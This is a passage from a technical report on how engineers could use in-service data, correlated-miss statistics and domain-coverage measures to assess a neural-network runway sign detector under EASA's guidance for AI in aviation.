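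Conservative Bayesian inference could limit the damage, since the engineers would take only a cautious statement from the model, such as 90% confidence in an upper limit on the error rate. They would still have to justify the 90%, for example by applying the model to many earlier classifiers and checking how often their error rates in service stayed below the predicted limits. There are too few published case studies to do that, and none comes from an aircraft.

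The engineers must also avoid using the same evidence twice. If they use the first month of silent running to estimate how often each cell occurs and to label the cells, that month's data has already shaped the prior, so only encounters from later months can count as new data in the update.

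## The case for using in-service data to check the assessment

Even a long silent run cannot show how a detector will perform in five years. One response is to use tests, simulation and silent running to support approval, then use in-service data to check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold.

Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than the miss rate. Pai's limit for the sign detector assumes two signs per flight. If aircraft on some routes pass three, the budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight allows only 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The fleet of 100 aircraft makes 300 flights a day, so a few days of flying would reveal the third sign, whereas detecting it from missed signs alone would take months.

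The mix of conditions is another such assumption. If low sun rose from 5% to 10% of airline A's encounters and clear weather fell by the same amount, the miss rate would go from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The airline could notice the change within weeks from the times, headings and weather of its flights, before anyone had found a missed sign. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the boundaries of the operational design domain from data and using them in service for early warning that the system is about to leave the domain. The warning concerns only the conditions, so it would not reveal a detector that performs worse than expected within the domain. EASA notes that monitoring the boundaries is fairly simple for tables of sensor values and much harder for images.

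### What EASA wants applicants to record

EASA calls this activity continuous safety assessment, and its draft guidance of February 2023 contains two objectives for it. Under the first, ICSA-01, the applicant identifies which data the aircraft or operator must record. The data should reveal problems and worsening trends that could reduce the safety margin, and show whether design assumptions hold, especially those about the operational design domain.

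For the sign detector, a useful record would include the 12 images from each approach, the network's outputs, the model version, the aircraft's position, the weather and the crew's response. The crew's response is sensitive because how quickly they brake after an alert also shows how well they were looking out. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that operators should use pilots' data only with their collective consent and never to punish them.

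The second objective, ICSA-02, is to use the data. The applicant sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, monitors events and trends, and resolves any problems. EASA leaves the numbers to the applicant. For example, the target value could be the assumed miss rate, the threshold could be the number of misses that starts an investigation, and the evaluation period could be the number of encounters each review covers.

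The final version of March 2024 keeps most of this but changes who does what and when:

| Draft, 2023 | Final version, 2024 |
|---|---|
| The objectives are ICSA-01 and ICSA-02. | They become SA-02 and SA-03. |
| The applicant sets thresholds as part of the continuous assessment. | The applicant sets metrics and thresholds in preparation for it. |
| ICSA-02 includes monitoring and resolving problems. | SA-03 covers the preparation, and a separate provision for organisations, ORG-03, applies alongside it. |
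| No method is named for aircraft. | Aircraft applicants could use candidate certification maintenance requirements. |
| Maintenance and training systems need only the continuous assessment. | EASA plans an initial risk assessment for these as well. |

Engineers propose a certification maintenance requirement, which can become a compulsory check at fixed intervals, when a safety analysis depends on someone finding a hidden failure in time. Under the same approach, reviewing the detector's misses could become a scheduled task, like testing a standby pump. Both versions also require an initial assessment for equipment on aircraft, so service data cannot replace the evidence for approval under either.

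EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. These requirements are meant to suit every kind of aviation, and a second proposal will link them to existing regulations.

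EASA took comments on Proposed Issue 03, its 2026 draft of the concept paper, until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the opening chapters, reports that the draft allows for service experience from "shadow operations", which resemble silent running. It also reports that a system shown to make flying safer could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, within firm limits. If that summary is right and the final text keeps both ideas, operational data could help to gain an approval as well as check it.

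### From a missed sign to a correction

Part 21, the European rules for certifying aircraft and their parts, already requires manufacturers to collect, investigate and analyse data on problems with their products in service, and to report potentially unsafe conditions. If an investigation confirms an unsafe condition, a remedy and a deadline are chosen, and the authority then issues an airworthiness directive that obliges operators to carry out the remedy. Air traffic service providers must also specify monitoring criteria in the safety assessment of any change before they introduce it.

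This process usually begins with an event that somebody noticed. A failed camera leads to a defect report, but a sign that the system misses goes unreported if the pilots see it themselves. A single miss also isn't evidence of an unsafe condition, because the assessment allows one miss in 5,000 encounters. EASA's objectives address this by making the number of misses a reason to investigate.

The remedy also differs from the one for hardware, because a retrained network starts without a service record. EASA does not allow the network to learn during operation instead. Objective ET-03 in the 2023 draft requires that the system have no capability of adaptive learning. The final version reuses that number for data protection, but EASA told Halldale that the 2025 proposal still prohibits learning in service. Engineers must therefore retrain the network offline and introduce the new version through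 a controlled, documented change. The prohibition also makes monitoring possible, because a network that changed from week to week would have no single miss rate to compare with a threshold.

Developing and approving a new version takes time, so the operator has to decide whether to keep using the old one in the meantime. Switching it off may not be safer, because a detector whose miss rate has doubled to 4 × 10⁻⁴ still finds 99.96% of signs, and without it the crew would get no alerts. If pilots keep looking out as the assessment assumes, the operator is better off leaving the detector on and warning crews about the conditions in which it fails. Switching it off makes more sense when the problem is false alerts, or when pilots have come to rely on the detector.

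### An alert threshold for the sign detector

Suppose engineers review the sign detector after every 50,000 encounters, which takes the fleet of 100 aircraft 83 days. A detector exactly at the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter would average 10 misses per review. The engineers want a threshold that such a detector would reach in no more than 5% of reviews. If encounters are independent, the number of misses follows the Poisson distribution used for the cameras, and the chance of reaching a threshold is 1 minus the total probability of all smaller numbers of misses.

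With 10 misses expected, that chance is 8.3% for a threshold of 15 and 4.9% for a threshold of 16, so the engineers choose 16. If the miss rate doubles, the expected number becomes 20 and the review detects the change with a probability of 84%. Other review lengths give these results, where a false alarm means an unnecessary investigation:

| Encounters per review | Days for the fleet | Threshold | False-alarm probability | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
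|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 15,000 | 25 | 7 | 3.4% | 39% |
| 25,000 | 42 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 50,000 | 83 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 167 | 29 | 3.4% | 97% |

More frequent reviews do not fully make up for their low power. Ten reviews of 5,000 encounters have a 79% chance of detecting a doubled rate at least once, and a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. A single review of 50,000 is more likely to detect the doubled rate and less likely to produce a false alarm. Even so, 20 years of such reviews would produce about four false alarms for a detector that stayed exactly at the limit.

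The 84% also assumes that the rate doubled before the review period began. If it doubles halfway through, the expected number of misses is 15 and the chance of an alert is only 43%. The engineers would probably have to wait for the next review.

They can investigate as soon as the sixteenth miss occurs instead of waiting until the end of a period. If the miss rate is twice the limit, this happens after 40,000 encounters on average, or 67 days. At ten times the limit it takes 13 days, and at a hundred times, little more than one day. A larger fleet would reach the sixteenth miss sooner, but the detector would still have missed 16 signs by then.

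A better detector is harder to monitor because it produces fewer misses to count. If its true miss rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, the expected number of misses in 50,000 encounters is 2.5. A threshold of 6 misses keeps the false-alarm probability at 4.2%, but the chance of detecting a doubled rate falls to 38%. Restoring that chance to 84% would take 200,000 encounters, or 11 months. A doubled rate would still be only half the limit, so the airline may not need to act. But it would show that the original estimate no longer holds, which EASA's objectives also cover. The engineers could therefore set two thresholds, one based on the limit and the other on the estimate.

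All these figures assume that reviewers find every miss. If they found only half, a component with twice the permitted miss rate would appear to meet the requirement.

### Updating the assessment

EASA suggests repeating the initial safety analysis with data from service. After a year, the fleet of 100 aircraft has encountered 219,000 signs. If the detector missed 22 of them, the chi-square formula gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ per flight with two signs. The fault tree allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, so the assessment appears to hold.

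The result changes if five of the misses occurred in the first half of the year and 17 in the second. With a constant miss rate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. For the second half alone, the upper bound is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, above the limit. The detector may still meet its target, but the latest data no longer support that conclusion at 95% confidence.

The alert threshold would probably not have revealed this, because 17 misses in six months is only about eight per 50,000 encounters. Engineers need to look at trends as well as totals. They should choose the periods before looking at the data, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the year will find one that makes the detector look better or worse.

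### The traffic detector

A system that spots other aircraft may become one of the first real cases. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's presentation for the agency, lists visual traffic detection among the uses of AI. EASA's expected date for a first approval has moved. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the framework would allow certification of a system assisting a human operator in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In a separate report, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that a system warning of runway overruns might come first and traffic detection second, both within 12 months.

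CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Soudain later said EASA might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. It is unclear whether EASA has done so. EASA (2026) lists the agency's recent AI work in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities and mentions no approval. This is weak evidence that EASA has not certified the system, because the list covers guidance, research and proposed rules and might omit a certified product.

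It is also unclear what terms EASA set, or would set, for the in-service assessment. Under the 2024 objectives, the applicant would have to choose the data, metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods before the system entered service. The aircraft could record each camera detection together with the positions that nearby aircraft transmit. Comparing the two would reveal many of the camera's misses without anyone labelling images. It would not reveal when the camera missed aircraft that transmit nothing, which are the aircraft a pilot most needs it to find.

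Such a system might be quick to monitor. Suppose it were allowed to miss one in 100 encounters (an invented figure). At that rate, we would expect about ten misses in 1,000 encounters, and the threshold of 16 would work as it does for 50,000 signs. If 100 light aircraft each met two others a day, they would record enough encounters for a review in five days.

### Limits on criticality, and the American position

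EASA's refusal to accept assurance levels A and B is meant to be temporary. The 2023 draft of its guidance only anticipated this limit. The 2024 version states it, because EASA has little operating experience with the guidance and methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives don't exist yet. EASA will reconsider once there is more experience with machine learning. It told Halldale that the 2025 proposal also limits criticality at first. In the same Halldale article, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that share decisions or actions with a human.

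In-service data can therefore also test the approval method itself. Suppose the first 20 approved classifiers all stay within their limits. If they are a fair sample of the classifiers the method approves, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong assessments is still 14%. That bound would apply only to functions like those 20, at levels C and D.

The US FAA published a roadmap for AI in 2024. Christensen and colleagues consider both the roadmap and EASA's concept paper initial guidance. The FAA has also been working out requirements on individual projects, such as Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude function.

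American and European engineers are writing a common standard in a joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. It is called ARP6983 in the United States (AS6983 in earlier drafts) and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. In the meantime, EASA can apply its guidance to a single aircraft project through a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with a particular issue. EASA could therefore agree to quite different monitoring rules for two applicants.

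### Flying before the evidence arrives

Monitoring limits how long an error lasts, but it cannot protect the flights that supply the data. This matters little for the sign alert, because the alert only backs up the pilots. If the system braked or steered the aircraft by itself, each miss could cause an accident.

Monitoring also slows down as the permitted failure rate falls. The table shows how long 1,000 aircraft would take to complete a review in which a detector at the limit would miss ten signs:

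| Severity of a missed sign | Limit per sign | Encounters per review | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50,000 | 8 days |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 million | 2.3 years |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 500 million | 228 years |

For a major failure, the airline could investigate after the first miss instead of waiting for the sixteenth. A detector at the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ has a 5% chance of missing at least one sign in about 25,600 encounters, which the fleet of 100 aircraft completes in 43 days. That chance rises to only 10% if the miss rate is double the limit, but to over 99% if it is a hundred times the limit. The first weeks of service can therefore expose a badly wrong assessment, like those of the 10% of airliner types that are bad in Strigini's example, but not one that is wrong by a factor of two. Evidence from before approval has to rule out smaller errors,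 and for hazardous functions it has to provide nearly all the assurance.

The time needed for a correction also matters. If the sign alert's miss rate is double the limit from the first day, the sixteenth miss comes after 67 days on average, by which time a detector at the limit would have missed eight. If the airline then keeps the system on for the six months engineers take to retrain the network, obtain approval and install it, the fleet will encounter another 110,000 signs and the detector will miss about 44, which is 22 more than permitted. Most of the excess comes after the sixteenth miss, so a quicker correction would prevent more misses than a more sensitive threshold.

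An airline can reduce the excess by starting with fewer aircraft. With 10 instead of 100, the sixteenth miss comes after 667 days on average, but the detector misses only about four more signs during the six months of correction. The total is about 20 misses in 28 months, compared with 60 in eight months for the full fleet.

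## Are successive observations independent?

The target of 15,000 clean encounters, the Bayesian updates and the alert thresholds all assume that encounters are independent, so that after missing one sign, the detector is no more likely than usual to miss another. This assumption is usually reasonable for cameras, but a classifier fails on particular inputs, and similar inputs tend to arrive together.

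### Why misses cluster

The detector's 12 images span about 1.2 seconds. If they are evenly spaced, the aircraft moves about 1.5 metres from one image to the next, and a sign 85 metres away looks only about 2% larger. The weather, the light and any dirt on the lens stay the same. If the network misses the sign in one image, it will often miss it in the next.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, ask whether an error on one frame makes an error on the next more likely. It need not if the network has a flaw so narrow that changing a single pixel would avoid the error. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies such isolated misses, where a detector finds an object in every frame of a sequence except one. But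 Cima and colleagues expect errors on several frames in a row when the conditions are hard or the training data barely cover them.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how much the independence assumption matters with an example from driving. A laser-based detector had followed a car for some time, then missed it three times in a row before finding it again. The car was still there throughout, and the detector probably missed it because it was distant and black surfaces absorb laser light. If the tracking software initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the car's existence and the detector misses 5% of the time, three misses in a row reduce that probability to 11% if misses are independent, but only to 87.5% if they tend to persist. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tested.

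Misses also cluster over longer periods. Flights to one airport pass the same signs, and the detector can miss a faded or half-hidden sign on every visit. Low sun one evening can affect every aircraft that taxis in the same direction. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the same pattern in conventional software, where operating conditions drift into a region of inputs that make the program fail, and stay there for a while.

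Adding aircraft doesn't make the observations independent. All the aircraft carry the same network, so additional aircraft add evidence only to the extent that they encounter different scenes.

### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai says that engineers must verify the detector on correlated images like those it will receive, not with the binomial formula. He argues that the requirements he derived from the formula are still valid, because they meet the safety objective by construction and he used the formula only to define them. He adds that random behaviour lies between that of a perfect network and that of one that always fails, and concludes that any network shown to meet the requirements will also meet the objective.

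This is true of his requirement for whole signs, which restates the objective, but not of his requirement for single images. The 10% figure follows from the objective only if misses are independent, and a real network's misses can cluster more than random ones do. The 10% is therefore not proof of safety, though it is a reasonable design target. Meeting it is also unnecessary, because a network that missed exactly two images on every approach would miss 17% of images but would never miss a sign.

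### How correlation changes the miss rate per sign

The beta-binomial model shows how quickly the 10% stops being enough. It gives each approach its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. Some approaches are then easy and others hard, which makes misses on the same approach correlated. With ρ for the correlation between two images from one approach, and B for the beta function, the model is

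```
P(k misses) = C(12, k) × B(k + a, 12 − k + b) / B(a, b)

a = p × (1 − ρ) / ρ
b = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) / ρ
```

If p and ρ are both 0.1, a is 0.9 and b is 8.1. A miss in one image then raises the chance of a miss in any other image of that sign from 10% to 19%. For a network that misses 10% of images, the probabilities of at least 7 misses in 12, and so of missing the sign, are:

| Correlation between images | Probability of missing the sign | Multiple of the limit (2 × 10⁻⁴) |
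|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 363 |
| 1 (all 12 fail together) | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of just 0.011 eliminates the margin. At a correlation of 0.1, the network would have to miss less than 0.9% of images to meet the limit, a requirement about eleven times stricter than Pai's.

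Even the correct correlation doesn't determine what fraction of signs the network misses. Suppose that, as at airline A, the weather is clear on 80% of approaches, rainy on 15% and sunny with a low sun on 5%. The network misses 8% of images in clear weather, 12% in rain and 36% in low sun, and the misses are independent within each kind of weather. The network still misses 10% of images overall, and the correlation is about 0.04. It misses 4.9 × 10⁻³ of signs, almost all of them in low sun. The beta-binomial model with the same average and correlation gives 1.5 × 10⁻³, less than a third of that.

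The cause of the misses therefore matters as well as their number. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain causes the errors, they consider it reasonable to treat each error as independent, given that it is raining. If the other vehicle's reflective surface causes them, the problem recurs in every frame. They therefore let the formula that links single-frame errors to a dangerous sequence differ for each condition.

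The order of misses doesn't matter for the sign detector, but other systems depend on unbroken runs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car whose tracker loses a stopped vehicle after nine successive misses. After five more, the car crashes. If a detector missed 10% of frames independently, it would miss all of 14 given frames with probability 10⁻¹⁴. If each miss instead had a 50% chance of being followed by another, and the detector still missed 10% of frames on average, that probability would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. For this reason, the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) set the share of missed frames and the average duration of a gap separately.

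### What a million frames are worth

Correlated observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. For N observations in equal groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group and none between groups, it is

```
effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

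Suppose engineers record a million frames on 500 approaches, or 2,000 frames per approach, and ρ is 0.1. The denominator is 1 + 1,999 × 0.1, or 200.9, so the million frames are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones. That is less than a fifth of the 26,393 that Pai's sample-size calculation requires.

A faster camera would hardly help, because as m grows, the information from each approach levels off at the equivalent of 1/ρ independent frames, which here is ten. The engineers need more approaches that differ from one another.

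### Counting larger units

The simplest remedy is to count encounters instead of images, which removes the dependence between images from the same encounter. This reduces the 180,000 images from 15,000 encounters to 15,000 yes-or-no results. It discards useful detail, because an encounter with six missed images counts the same as one with none.

Encounters can still be correlated. The detector described earlier always misses one of an airline's 5,000 signs and never misses the others. If the signs are spread evenly over 60 airports, the correlation between encounters at the same airport is about 0.012, and by the formula 15,000 encounters are equivalent to about 3,800 independent ones. More flying cannot raise that figure much above 5,000, because later flights only pass the same signs again.

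Engineers can group the data by flight, airport or day and estimate the uncertainty from differences between groups. One way is to resample whole groups. For a record covering 60 airports, a computer draws 60 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the miss rate for that draw. After thousands of draws, the 95th percentile of the calculated rates serves as an approximate upper bound on the true miss rate. Drawing whole airports preserves the dependence between encounters at the same airport, which would be lost if encounters were drawn individually.

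Grouping observations by airport makes the sample much smaller. If every miss came from one airport, about 36% of the draws would leave that airport out and show no misses, so the bound would depend heavily on that airport. Grouping by airport alone also leaves some dependence in the data, because one storm can affect several airports and an aircraft can carry a dirty lens from one to another.

A hierarchical model can include several kinds of group at once. It gives each airport, day and aircraft its own effect on the miss rate, and estimates from the data how much these effects vary. Estimates for airports with few encounters also draw on data from the other airports. The model can also use the number of missed images on each approach, which encounter counts leave out. But predicting missed signs from missed images requires an assumption about rare, difficult approaches. In the weather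 example, a plausible but wrong assumption made the estimate a third of the true value.

### When the record contains no misses

Resampling fails if the detector has missed no signs in the record. Every sample drawn from that record will also contain no misses, so the upper bound is zero whether the record covers 60 airports or two.

The exact binomial method still works, but engineers have to decide what counts as one observation. Suppose the fleet passes 15,000 signs without a miss in 25 days, at the same 60 airports, and passes each of the 5,000 signs three times. If all encounters within a group always have the same result, the bounds are:

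| Independent unit | Number of units | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 15,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sign | 5,000 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Airport | 60 | 4.9 × 10⁻² |
| Day | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹ |

The last two rows are extreme, since a detector is unlikely to miss every sign at one airport and none at another. But estimating how misses cluster requires some misses, so a record with no misses cannot show which row is closest to the truth.

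Dependence can also help the engineers. If the result for a sign never changes and the airline will only use these 5,000 signs, the fleet has already checked all of them, and no sampling error remains. The bound for signs applies to an airline that will add new ones. In practice, the result changes with light and weather, so three passes are not a complete check.

Salako and Zhao studied how much confidence a failure-free record can justify when engineers doubt that observations are independent. In one of their examples, assessors are 70% confident that a reactor's protection software contains no faults. If they also give a 10% probability to positively correlated failures, then in the worst case their confidence that the software meets its limit can never exceed about 87.5%, however long the test. This is because the record is equally consistent with fault-free software and with software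 whose successes and failures come in long unbroken runs, if the whole test fell within a run of successes.

For software that nobody believes to be perfect, such as the sign detector, the worst case is that a long enough record without failures eventually lowers confidence. Correlation between successes becomes a better explanation for the record than a very small failure rate, since the test cases may have been easy. A few isolated failures can raise confidence because they show that failures do not persist, and with enough further successes confidence can approach 100%. Each failure still lengthens the test, and consecutive failures lengthen it more. These results describe the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with the assessors' statements, so they are not a reason to prefer a detector that fails. They show that more encounters without failures cannot by themselves settle a doubt about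 independence.

### Measuring the dependence

For a given detector, measurements could answer much of this question. Correlation within an approach is the easiest to measure because missed images are common. If the network misses 10% of images independently, the number missed per approach has a variance of 1.08. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.27. A few hundred varied approaches would be enough to detect that difference, and roughly a thousand would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.011, which is enough to eliminate the margin.

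The fleet of 100 aircraft passes a thousand signs in two days, but there may be no low sun in that time. Without low sun, the correlation in the weather example falls from 0.04 to 0.003, and the detector seems to miss 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ of signs, well within the limit, although its true miss rate is 24 times the limit. The measurement therefore has to cover many separate weather episodes, and engineers should count the episodes as well as the approaches.

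Dependence across flights and airports takes longer to measure. In a year, the fleet passes 219,000 signs, and a detector whose miss rate is at the limit misses about 44 of them, which makes 946 pairs of misses. If misses are independent and the 60 airports are equally busy, about 16 of those pairs should come from the same airport. Finding 100 such pairs would be strong evidence of clustering. The engineers can make the same comparison for pairs from the same flight, day or storm.

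The answers determine which data to collect next. If misses cluster by airport, the operator should fly the detector at more airports instead of flying longer at the same ones. If they cluster by weather, the operator needs data from more seasons, and adding aircraft at the same airports would do little to shorten the wait.

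## Do past flights represent future ones?

Data from more airports and seasons show how misses cluster, but they cover only past flights. The same network can meet its limit in one mix of conditions and exceed it in another, as at airlines A and B.

Suppose the sign detector misses 5 × 10⁻⁵ of signs by day, 5 × 10⁻⁴ at dusk and 5 × 10⁻³ in snow (invented figures). Its overall miss rate then depends on where and when the airline flies:

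| Flights | Day | Dusk | Snow | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present routes | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| New northern routes | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Present routes, months without snow | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The detector's miss rate is below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the present routes but above it on the northern ones. Encounters in snow are 1% of all encounters on the present routes but account for 36% of the misses. If snow's share of encounters rose to 2.2%, the miss rate would reach the limit.

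A longer test doesn't help if it includes no snowy conditions. The longest test considered earlier permits ten misses in 84,800 encounters and takes the fleet of 100 aircraft 142 days, so it could run entirely between spring and autumn. This detector would have an 84% chance of passing. In the same number of encounters on the northern routes, it would miss about 31 signs.

### Covering the domain and matching the profile

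Data cover the operational design domain if they include every kind of condition in it, but they match the operational profile only if those conditions appear in the proportions in which they occur in operation. EASA calls this match in proportions representativeness. A test with equal numbers of encounters by day, at dusk and in snow covers all three conditions, but its unweighted average rate would be 1.85 × 10⁻³, about 13 times the true rate on the present routes.

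Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured coverage for a network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the altitude difference into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, giving 192,000 combinations. They then removed combinations they judged could not lead to a near collision. For example, if the aircraft can close the gap at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, a difference of over 633 feet cannot shrink to 100 feet in ten seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Existing simulations covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%.

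The low figure is unsurprising because the simulations served a different purpose. Engineers can use the method to list the missing combinations and test them. But a single data point covers a combination even if the network's answer there is wrong, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also say the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. This is doubtful, because a wrong instruction could bring together two aircraft that were moving apart.

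A companion study covers representativeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared 1.97 million rows of simulated data with target distributions, one parameter at a time. One of their measures is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

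```
D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))
```

Here P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) is its share in the data. The values for time to closest approach filled every bin and had a divergence of 0.0002. The altitude differences spanned 93% of their range and filled 90% of the bins, but most were within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much broader. Their divergence was 1.04. In the study, a divergence of 0.5 or more is a failure.

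The chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, was not useful here because, with so many rows, it rejected even the near-perfect match for time to closest approach. Stefani and colleagues added Cramér's V, which divides the chi-squared statistic by the number of rows and takes the square root. By this measure, the altitude data were "good". They attribute the disagreement between Cramér's V and the divergence to the empty bins, to which the divergence is very sensitive. They had also chosen the target distributions by expert judgement, so a poor match may mean that the target was unrealistic.

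For the sign detector, a misleading record could score well on both measures. Suppose the target is the mix of conditions on the present routes and only one of 200,000 recorded encounters took place in snow. Every bin contains data, the divergence is 0.066 and Cramér's V is 0.10, and the study would rate both "good". But the miss rate estimated from the record would be about 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The measures reflect how common a condition is but not how often the detector fails in it. Stefani and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of observations per bin, which would solve this problem. Checking one parameter at a time has another weakness, because a record can contain the right shares of dusk and snow but no snow at dusk.

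These comparisons need a target distribution, but engineers have no obvious source for one. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose describing the domain in a table that gives each attribute's range, distribution and the sensor that measures it. They tried this on a collision-avoidance system and fully met eight of the eleven requirements they had taken from EASA's guidance. Their description has more than twice as many attributes as an earlier one for a similar system, which had six and gave no distributions. But they left the distribution blank for every attribute that varies, to be filled in once someone has collected data. If engineers then use the same data to fill in the distribution and to check it, the two will match whatever the flights are like. For the sign detector, timetables and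 airport weather records would provide an independent target.

The list of attributes may be incomplete. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the domain as specified but would lie outside it if the specification included another parameter. The domain of their take-off component, mentioned earlier, specifies only altitude and Mach number. In unusually warm air, the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, so the component receives a normal-looking input but gives an answer suited to other conditions. Monitoring may not reveal this, because it checks only the listed parameters. Similarly, if new airports light their signs with lamps that flicker on camera and the sign detector's domain doesn't mention lighting, a match on every listed parameter would offer no protection.

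Deciding whether data are representative requires judgement, even with software tools. For an EASA research project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested a range of methods on aviation data, including images of aircraft damage. They report in *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) that most of the methods were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness and that experts still have to interpret the results.

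### Weighting the record

If engineers know the new mix of conditions, they can adjust the old record to fit it. Stratified estimation divides the encounters into groups, or strata, calculates a miss rate for each and weights it by that stratum's share of future encounters. The cell-based reliability model described earlier uses the same sum with far smaller groups. With w for the future share, n for the number of encounters, m for the number of misses and p for the miss rate in stratum i, the formulas are

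```
estimated miss rate = Σ w_i × (m_i / n_i)

variance ≈ Σ w_i² × p_i × (1 − p_i) / n_i
```

Suppose that in 11 months on the present routes, the fleet passes 200,000 signs and the detector misses 28. The chi-square formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, just within the limit. For the northern routes, the same record gives:

| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Future share | Contribution to miss rate | Share of variance |
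|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 180,000 | 9 | 80% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5% |
| Dusk | 18,000 | 9 | 15% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9% |
| Snow | 2,000 | 10 | 5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 88.6% |
| **Total** | **200,000** | **28** | | **3.65 × 10⁻⁴** | |

The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. About 52,000 encounters on the northern routes themselves would give the same precision. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 2,000 encounters in snow. Another 200,000 encounters without snow would reduce the standard error only to 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, while another 2,000 in snow would reduce it to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

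The most efficient sample gives each stratum a number of encounters proportional to w × √(p × (1 − p)). For the northern routes, 28% of the encounters would then be in snow, and an estimate from 200,000 encounters would have a standard error of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, a third of the original. An airline can record more encounters in snow by fitting the recording equipment first to the aircraft that fly north in winter.

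Some conditions, such as the height of the sun, vary continuously and don't divide naturally into strata. Engineers can then weight each encounter separately:

```
weight of x = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

estimated miss rate = (1/n) × Σ weight of x × 1_f(x)
```

P_old and P_new are the probabilities of encounter x in the old and new mixes, and 1_f(x) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For the three conditions above, a miss has a weight of 5 in snow, 1.67 at dusk and 0.89 by day. The weights of the 28 misses add up to 73, which again gives 3.65 × 10⁻⁴.

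Weighting cannot correct for a condition that never occurred in the record, and it is almost as unreliable for one that occurred rarely. If a mild winter produces only 200 encounters in snow, there is a 37% chance that the detector will miss none of them. In that case, the weighted estimate for the northern routes would be 1.15 × 10⁻⁴, well within the limit. But the upper bound on the miss rate in snow would be 1.5%, so snow alone could contribute 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. Engineers should therefore check the bound for each important condition as well as the total.

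Weighting also assumes that the miss rate within each condition stays the same. If snow at the old airports leaves the signs readable but snow at the new ones half buries them, "snow" covers two conditions with different miss rates, and the estimate is wrong.

### How conditions change in service

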